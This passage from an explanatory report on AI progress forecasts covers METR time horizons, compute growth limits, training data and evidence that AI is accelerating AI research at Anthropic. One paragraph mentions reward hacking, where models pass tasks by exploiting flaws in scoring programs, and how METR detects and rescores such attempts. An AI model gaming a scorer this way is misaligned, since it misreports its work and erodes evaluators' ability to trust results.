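A horizon of 67 working years is hard to interpret because no single person has ever completed such a task, so there is no human time to compare it with. Companies finish projects of that size by splitting them among many people, but METR counts only work that doesn't divide easily into independent parts. For example, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. At most, a horizon this long would mean that length alone no longer limits AI on tasks of this kind.

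Measurement would become impractical well before that. METR would need to start timing people on a two-year task by the end of 2028 to have a result by December 2030, and by then the models it wanted to test might be out of date.

### How reliable are the long measurements?

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. The projection above therefore starts at the limit of what METR could reliably measure.

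To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks a model often fails and tasks it usually completes. By early 2026, few of its tasks were still difficult enough. Cotra described the set as nearly saturated and said she did not take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The upper end of that figure's interval is more than five times the central estimate, compared with about twice for GPT-4.

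Many of the human times are also estimates. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more. An estimate that was too long would make a model look more capable than it was, and one that was too short would make it look less capable.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these errors matter. The original analysis treats each human time as exact and ignores failed attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

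The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all task lengths by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger workers, their fast times would make long tasks seem shorter than they are, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR reports.

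Reward hacking has the opposite effect, since a model can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR looks for suspicious attempts using keyword searches, language models and manual checks. Several people then review these attempts and change the scores if necessary.

With so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions can substantially change a model's measured horizon. If a model passes 16 of 31 long tasks and reviewers then decide that three of the passes were cheating, its success rate falls from 52% to 42%. If those tasks alone determined the curve's position, and the curve was as steep as GPT-5's, the horizon would shrink by nearly 40%. That is a large change for one model, but much smaller than the thirtyfold difference between the seven-month and 4.3-month projections.

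### How much shorter is the 80% horizon?

An agent that fails half the time is of little use for work that is hard to check. Toby Ord has proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. His model assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, measured in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive material, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

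success rate = 2^(−t/h)

A task twice as long as the 50% horizon has a 25% success rate, and one three times as long has 12.5%. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon should be about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon.

The two models for which tdo collected both figures fall short of that prediction:

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
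|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

The measured ratio is closer to a fifth than a third. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's results suggest, since it always completes some tasks and always fails others. Suppose that, for some model, half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 10 hours. The 50% horizon is then 97 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, almost the same as o3's measured values. The failure rate could therefore be constant within each task even though the ratio for the whole set isn't a third.

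The difference grows at higher success rates. Ord's model puts the 99% horizon at 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or two minutes for GPT-5. Extending METR's logistic curve for GPT-5 gives about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

If the ratio between GPT-5's 80% and 50% horizons persisted, the 80% horizon in December 2030 would be about 750 hours with a seven-month doubling time and about 24,000 hours with a 4.3-month one. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay any given horizon by about 17 months at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. However, a reader of *METR Time Horizons* commented that the two had recently begun to diverge. Noise in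 the newest 50% estimates could explain this, but if the divergence is real, the projections for 80% are too high.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) fits a trend to METR's 80% horizon data for 2019 to 2025, with a doubling time of about seven months. It projects that by 2030 AI would be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5 by this measure.

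Two hundred times GPT-5's 80% horizon is 83 hours, or about two working weeks. That is a ninth of the 750 hours above, although both calculations use the same doubling time. Part of the difference comes from the end date. At seven months per doubling, a 200-fold gain over GPT-5 arrives around January 2030, and the horizon then triples by December. The rest comes from the starting point, because the horizon grew much faster between GPT-5's release and April 2026 than the seven-month trend would predict.

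"5,000 times more capable" is also a misleading way to describe a horizon 5,000 times as long, because the same multiple can represent very different gains in ability, as Fithian's flat stretch shows. O'Neill and colleagues themselves note that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

### Will the curve flatten?

An exponential trend can be the early part of an S-curve, which rises ever faster until an inflection point, then slows and levels off below a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's data support an S-curve about as well as an exponential. METR had tried an S-curve in its original paper and placed the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and placed the inflection point on June 6, 2025, eight months before their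 paper.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve fit past horizons closely, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But they measured error in minutes, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. Missing a 170-minute horizon by 10% adds far more error in minutes than missing a 4-minute horizon by half, so the shape of their curve depends mostly on a few models from 2025. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable.

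Results from later models have ruled out that particular curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's original estimates near the inflection date were 94 minutes for o3 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, which imply a ceiling of roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about three times that length, and GPT-6 Astra about ten times.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It treats ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. As the base-model curve levels off, the reasoning curve drives further growth, and the product can look exponential until reasoning slows too. This matches the two jumps between GPT-3.5 and o1. If this model is right, growth will continue only as long as researchers keep finding new methods.

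Their fit put the inflection point in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. METR's November update shows no slowdown, which counts against the second date, though five months is a short time to test it. The general argument doesn't depend on the date, because a later S-curve may or may not replace the reasoning curve.

METR replies that it has seen no slowing in the data, and that the early part of an S-curve is not enough to determine its ceiling. The following example shows why, using curves that all start at one hour and at first double about every four months.

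| Ceiling | After 12 months | After 56 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 hours | 16,400 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 8.0 hours | 14,100 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 7.9 hours | 940 hours |
| 100 hours | 7.5 hours | 99 hours |

After a year, the curves differ by at most 7%, while METR's intervals often extend to twice the central estimate or more. No analysis of the first year could therefore tell the curves apart, even though they eventually differ by a factor of more than 100.

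METR's point is a good answer to anyone who claims to have found the ceiling, but it also weakens the case for the exponential, because data that can't show where a ceiling is can't rule out one just above the latest model. Ge and colleagues make this more modest claim themselves. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are. Choosing between the curves for 2030 requires judging whether computing power will keep growing and new methods will keep appearing.

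### Horizons for other kinds of work

METR's tasks mostly involve software, and have clear instructions and answers a program can check. In separate work on other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons at any given time. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

A field with a much shorter horizon may be only a few years behind software if its horizon grows as quickly. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, which take 29 months if each doubling takes 4.3 months, or 47 months if each takes seven. If the software horizon were 4,096 hours in December 2030, a field with that gap would have a horizon of about 41 hours. A field with slower growth would fall further behind each year.

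The November tests also included work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can quickly check such work, which limits the use of reinforcement learning to train models on it.

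Results from inside AI companies differ even more from METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons inferred from the ECI with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. The inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. If both kinds of horizon grew at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would amount to a lag of about 22 months with a doubling time of 4.3 months, or 35 months with a doubling time of seven. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October 2026, so the gap was widening.

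## Can computing power keep growing until 2030?

Developers can probably keep raising training compute at close to its recent pace until about 2028. After that, chip production is likely to limit them, because AI already uses about half of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity. A slowdown that late would lower projections for 2030 only moderately, since most of the growth before 2030 would already have happened. It would affect the 2030s much more.

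### Why forecasters extrapolate inputs

Test scores are hard to project over many years because benchmarks saturate and researchers keep changing the tasks behind indices and time horizons. Computing power, money and electricity are easier to project because their units stay the same and companies have to plan them years ahead. Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, therefore projects inputs first and abilities second. In 2020, extending the trend in training compute would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

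This approach works only if the inputs keep growing, compute is the main limit on progress, and more compute keeps producing better models. Epoch AI argues that compute is the main limit because the most important new methods are those that let developers use more of it. But o1 performed much better than GPT-4o with probably less than 20% more training compute, and nobody could have used a compute trend to predict when that jump would happen.

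Training compute also accounts for only about 45% of the variation in GPQA scores between models, so other differences matter at least as much. The method applies only to abilities that have already begun to improve. In 2025, Epoch AI cited proving a substantial new theorem without help as an example of an ability that had not. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, according to 80,000 Hours.

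### Epoch AI's projection

The table gives the main trends in Epoch AI's report and what they imply for 2030. The figure for installed computing power comes from extending the growth rate over five years.

| Input | Growth per year | Level in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 4–5 times | About 10^29 operations |
| Hardware cost of the largest clusters | 1.9 times | About $200 billion |
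| Power for the largest training run | 2.1 times | About 10 gigawatts |
| Installed computing power of leading AI chips | 2.3 times | About 64 times the 2025 level |
| Training data | 2.7 times | Depends on synthetic data |

A training run of 10^29 operations would use about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models of 2025. The biggest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do it.

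Most past growth in training compute came from using more chips at once, with smaller contributions from longer training runs and better chips. Epoch AI doubts that runs will get much longer than a few months, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods could overtake a model still in training. Better chips should continue to help. Computing power per dollar has risen about 30% a year, and Epoch AI cites an analysis that found that performance could still improve at least 50-fold.

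Training compute can grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips only while a single training run uses a small part of that stock. The share was about 2.5% in 2025. If runs stay the same length and the stock grows 2.3 times a year, fourfold annual growth in training compute would raise the share to about 40% by 2030. Fivefold annual growth would raise it to more than 120%, which is impossible.

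The stock has since grown faster than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled in 2025. If the stock kept tripling every year, the largest training run would need about 11% of it in 2030 if the run's computing power grew fourfold a year, and 32% if it grew fivefold. Both are possible, though companies also need chips for experiments and for answering users. The projection therefore depends heavily on how fast the world can make chips.

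Epoch AI considers cost the most worrying constraint. A $200 billion cluster would cost close to 1% of US GDP, but a company would use it for many jobs, so each model's share would be in the billions. Epoch AI thinks investors could justify the spending if AI companies' revenue kept tripling every year, since they would see returns at each stage before paying for the next. Weak returns, a recession, a war or strict regulation could break the trend.

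Few power plants produce as much as 10 gigawatts. But a developer can split a training run among several data centers, as Google did with Gemini Ultra, and can add its own gas turbines or solar panels with batteries. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the report, concludes that electricity is unlikely to limit training before 2028 and that developers could probably solve the problem after that. If AI's demand for electricity grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, AI would use about 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030.

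Running models could also compete with training for chips. Epoch AI expects developers to expand both, because each can partly replace the other. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to answer users and 1 to train its model. If ten times as much training lets the model give equally good answers with a tenth of the compute, the company could use 10 units for each and cut its total from 101 to 20. Available figures fit a rough balance, with 60% to 80% of compute going to running models.

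### Will developers run out of text?

The supply of human-written text probably won't support this growth until 2030, but other data might. Epoch AI estimates that there are between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public text. At about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^29 operations would need about 580 trillion tokens, and a smaller model trained with the same compute would need more. On current trends, the largest runs could use up this text before 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

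Images, video and audio might enlarge the stock of training data tenfold or more, but their value is uncertain because training on them may not improve abilities that customers will pay for.

Synthetic data, which models write, is the more promising source. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 37 trillion a year. During reasoning training, DeepSeek's R1 turned an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers into trillions of tokens of attempted solutions. Software can check those attempts and keep the good ones, which is why 80,000 Hours thinks reasoning training largely removes the data bottleneck.

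*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It predicts that natural text will run out around 2029 and points to signs that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities the pretrained model already had. If so, synthetic data would help models use their existing abilities without adding many new ones. AI's recent solutions to open mathematics problems are evidence against a strong version of this view in fields where answers can be checked. They are weaker evidence about business strategy or writing, where a program can't reliably separate good attempts from bad ones.

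### A 125-fold increase, or 3,000-fold?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a forecast that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data. It also gives a figure of roughly 3,000-fold for growth by then if the recent pace of about five times a year continued.

Most of the gap between the estimates comes from compounding. Five years of fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by 3,125, while a 125-fold rise requires growth of only 2.6 times a year. Epoch AI's 1,000-fold projection is in between, at about four times a year. The 125-fold rise could also come from three years of fivefold growth, ending in 2028, followed by no growth.

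All three figures depend on continued investment. The Safety Report puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and expects the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. It warns that companies might cut spending sharply if their investments don't produce revenue, which would make further gains depend more on better algorithms.

### Spending and supply in 2026

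So far, spending has kept up with the projections. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, about three times what it spent in 2025.

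OpenAI has also disclosed the power capacity of its data centers. Epoch AI used this to estimate the company's computing power, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| End of year | Power capacity | Estimated computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 100,000 H100s |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 400,000 H100s |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million H100s |

Power tripled each year while computing power grew about fourfold, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

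When chips are scarce, spending can grow faster than computing power. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose about 30% in early 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors computing power under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals. The extra cost helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third, even as revenue rose to $17 billion.

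The largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, pay for much of the construction. In June, Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027. First-quarter spending came within 1% of Epoch's earlier projection. Even so, Axios reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand (*AI's compute wars*, 2026).

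Early signs suggest that the global stock is growing more slowly. In January, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3 times a year. By November, Epoch AI put the growth over a year at 2.6 times. The two figures may measure capacity differently, so the slowdown could be smaller than it looks. Supply can also rise in bursts. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

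Counting arithmetic operations also leaves out improvements in memory and in the connections between chips. Both affect how quickly a model can answer, especially when it works as an agent over many steps. Epoch AI's index of hardware performance includes both, and by that measure capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year. The number of agents that companies can run could therefore grow rapidly even if growth in raw computing power slows.

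### Why growth could slow after 2028

Part of today's growth comes from AI developers taking a larger share of existing resources, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips, measured by computing power, at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the global stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the global stock.

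To maintain fourfold growth, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, even as chips improved. Doubling annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

The same limit applies to chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes all of the world's leading AI chips, according to 80,000 Hours. Until recently, its most advanced production lines mostly made chips for phones, so AI companies could expand by taking over existing capacity. AI chips now use about half of that capacity. Doubling AI chip production once more would use all of it, and further growth would depend on new factories and the machines inside them.

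The most important of those machines print circuits onto silicon using extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. Even at full output, ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3, or about 1.6, each year. The 20% figure is an informed estimate based partly on remarks by Dylan Patel, who runs a semiconductor research firm.

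Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects an even sharper slowdown for the same reason. It puts annual growth in global AI compute at 3.4 times historically, about 2.2 times now and 1.25 times by 2031.

The drop would probably be gradual, because slower growth in production takes time to affect the total stock. Suppose the stock has been tripling every year, so two-thirds of it was produced in the past year. If annual production then grows by a factor of only 1.56 each year, the stock still doubles in the first year, then grows by a factor of 1.8 in the second and 1.7 in the third.

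Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the delay at each scale of investment:

| What a developer needs | Investment | Time required |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
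| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On this estimate, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, so investors have to wait longer to see whether one expansion has paid off before funding the next. OpenAI's stock of computing hardware was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but the added delays would push that back to about 2035.

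The forecast has looked too cautious so far, since OpenAI's compute spending has tripled in 2026. Companies can also build data centers faster than usual. Elon Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, while comparable projects typically take one to two years. But Colossus used chips from existing factories, and building data centers faster doesn't remove a limit on chip production.

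Electricity could become a second limit. 80,000 Hours estimates that at current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Ten times as many chips would need 40% or more, which would require building power plants on a huge scale. A lack of skilled labor or permits could hold back construction even if the money were available.

### Could trillions in revenue loosen these limits?

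The best reply to this argument, also from 80,000 Hours, is that enough money can often overcome supply limits. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on factories and equipment over the past five years. Nolan reported that Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. If AI revenue reached trillions of dollars, chipmakers and their suppliers would have a strong reason to expand much faster. AI companies could also pay two or three times as much for electricity, because it is a small part of the cost of running a model.

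Investors already lend against future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for chips that Anthropic will lease, and $15.2 billion pays for five data centers. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

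Much of that debt depends on other companies' credit, however. Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip loans if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google made similar promises for the data centers. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion for chips without Broadcom's protection, but charged 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Part of the difference is because Broadcom-backed lenders are repaid first. A developer can borrow far more than its current revenue when suppliers with strong credit back it, though these loans don't show how much it could borrow alone.

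Revenue is growing fast enough to make the reply plausible. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. But a new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build, so one started at the end of 2026 would open between the end of 2030 and the end of 2031. Upgrades to existing factories take about two years, so orders placed in 2027 could still add chips by 2029, if ASML can deliver the machines.

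High revenue could therefore soften a slowdown before 2030 and might end one in the early 2030s. To prevent a slowdown, chipmakers would need to commit to a large expansion very soon, before they know whether AI will earn trillions. They have good reason to hesitate, since an unused factory would be extremely expensive.

### The one-time boost from reinforcement learning

Developers have also raised scores by moving compute into reinforcement learning on reasoning. In 2024, this kind of training used a tiny fraction of training compute, so it could grow much faster than the total. 80,000 Hours reports that it now uses more than half. From here on, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

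If reinforcement learning's share of training compute rose from 1% to 60% in two years while total training compute quadrupled each year, reinforcement learning compute would grow 960-fold, because the total would grow 16-fold and the share 60-fold. Over the next two years, with the share constant, it would grow only 16-fold. If accuracy on a test rises 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, as it did on o1's mathematics plot, it would rise about 45 points in the first two years and about 18 in the next two.

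This would slow progress even if chip production never slowed. The pace since o1 may include a boost that developers have nearly used up, which is a reason for caution about extending the trend of 14 ECI points a year to 2030. The share could still rise from 60% toward 100%, but that is less than a twofold increase, and a developer that stopped pretraining would have no new base models to improve.

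No slowdown had appeared on the ECI by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored well above the trend. One possible reason is that developers have returned to larger pretraining runs. 80,000 Hours considers this the leading explanation for the strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model. Because pretraining had been growing more slowly, it may have room to grow faster for a while. Researchers could also find another method that, like reasoning training in 2024, starts with a small share of compute and has room to expand.

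### How much would slower growth delay AI?

The delay depends mainly on whether algorithms keep improving. If computing power grows 3 times a year, it grows 9-fold in two years. At 1.5 times a year, the same 9-fold growth takes:

ln(9) / ln(1.5) ≈ 5.4 years

Effective compute also includes better algorithms. If efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows 9 times a year before the slowdown and 4.5 times a year after it. Two years of the earlier growth, a factor of 81, then takes:

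ln(81) / ln(4.5) ≈ 2.9 years

Efficiency might not keep tripling, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas. They also need more people as discoveries become harder. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, but no company can grow that fast for long without running short of trained researchers to hire. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in both compute and the research workforce slowed dramatically, progress that now takes two years could take five to seven.

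The next table applies these delays to the ECI. It starts from Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 and adds 14 points a year until the end of 2028, when compute growth slows from 3x to 1.5x a year. It assumes that each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points.

| Yearly efficiency gain after 2028 | Time to match two years of earlier growth | ECI at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown in compute or efficiency | 2 years | 232 |
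| 3 times | 2.9 years | 223 |
| 2 times | 4.0 years | 218 |
| 1.5 times | 5.4 years | 214 |

Even the worst case here lowers the 2030 score by 18 points, less than the 33 points lost by choosing a trend of 6 points a year instead of 14. The slowdown's timing matters as much as its severity. If the milder slowdown, with efficiency still tripling, began at the end of 2026 instead of 2028, the 2030 score would also be about 214.

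The effect looks larger when measured by the time horizon, which doubles with about every 5 ECI points. A loss of 9 points would make the horizon about 3.5 times shorter in December 2030, and a loss of 18 points would make it about 12 times shorter. These estimates may be slightly too pessimistic, because the world's stock of chips would keep growing faster than 1.5 times a year for the first few years after production slowed.

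## Could AI that does AI research speed up the trend?

AI that helps with AI research could make progress faster than past trends suggest, and at Anthropic it probably already has. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. A single doubling also doesn't mean the pace will keep rising. Whether it does depends on how quickly research problems get harder and how much of the work AI can speed up.

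### How the feedback loop works

Better models help researchers write code, run experiments and analyze results. Faster research then produces better models, which speed up research again. This feedback is often called recursive self-improvement, although METR (2026) notes that people define the term in very different ways. The feedback can begin long before AI can do research on its own.

A simple equation shows when the loop speeds progress up:

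g = c × L^a × K^b / A^d

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and g is its growth rate. L is research labor, including work done by AI. K is the computing power available for experiments, and c is a constant. The exponents a and b set how much adding labor and compute speeds up that growth. The exponent d sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Before AI contributed much to AI research, developers hired more people and bought more chips every year. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this growth offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so progress kept a steady pace.

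The loop begins when research labor, L, depends on efficiency, A. Suppose L doubles whenever A doubles, because a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If experiment compute stays fixed, g is proportional to A^(a − d), so progress speeds up when a is greater than d and slows down when a is smaller. The table uses a = 0.5 and assumes the first doubling takes eight months, which is close to the usual estimate of a threefold gain per year.

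| Value of d | Change in pace with each doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% faster | 2.3 months | 3.9 years |
| 0.5 | None | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| 0.7 | 13% slower | 28 months | 13.5 years |

In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about five years, though some physical limit would stop this long before then. In the last row, AI keeps adding research labor, but progress still slows because problems get harder faster than the extra labor can offset.

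Nobody has measured these exponents well. In a 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's forecasting page, *The future of AI*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and called for experiments to improve them.

### Experiments and work that must be done in sequence

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the most informative tests can require many chips. In the last row of the table, experiment compute is fixed. If it doubled every time efficiency doubled, and b were also 0.5, the pace would rise by 23% with each doubling instead of falling by 13%. A slowdown in chip production would therefore weaken the loop as well as limit the size of training runs.

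The equation also assumes that more labor can partly make up for a lack of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tested this with data from four AI companies. In one version, labor and compute could replace each other, so a large AI workforce could keep progress accelerating without many more chips. In a second version, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, each was of little use without the other, so adding AI researchers without adding chips would do little to speed up progress.

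Adding researchers also helps less when one step depends on the result of another. Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 days, and 20 of those days go to steps that have to happen in order. Ten researchers could finish in 28 days at best, and a thousand would still need just over 20, so adding researchers could never make the project more than five times as fast.

In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that this could delay very rapid progress even after AI had fully automated research. A company might have millions of virtual researchers but still be limited by its ability to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. AI that thinks faster would shorten some of the sequential steps, but a month-long training run would still take a month unless the run itself became more efficient.

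### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

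The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The table shows the pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace.

| Estimate | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, making nearly two years of progress in one year. METR judged overall that the company's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled from its level between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

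METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

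Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not resolve the uncertainty.

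Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August, the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's findings suggest it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

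### Anthropic's index and the jump at Mythos Preview

The AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, uses the same general method but different data. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method, explains that the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a score of 160 on the AECI is not equivalent to 160 on the ECI. The AECI can include unreleased models and tests that outsiders have never seen, which makes it more current but harder to check.

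Anthropic measures acceleration by fitting two straight lines to its scores and dividing the slope of the second by that of the first. The result depends heavily on where the second line begins. In April 2026, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview gave two versions:

| Start of the second line | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.9 |
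| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.3 |

The second ratio is so large because Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, which was only two months older. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken about six months. A line that covers two months and ends with an unusually strong model is weak evidence of the pace over a whole year.

The jump also wasn't clear evidence of a feedback loop. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not help from AI. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend. A larger pretraining run, the explanation 80,000 Hours favors, could produce this pattern, because one unusually large model would be far above the others.

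Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that the apparent acceleration was a single jump at Mythos Preview and that progress otherwise kept its old pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that harder to believe and raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

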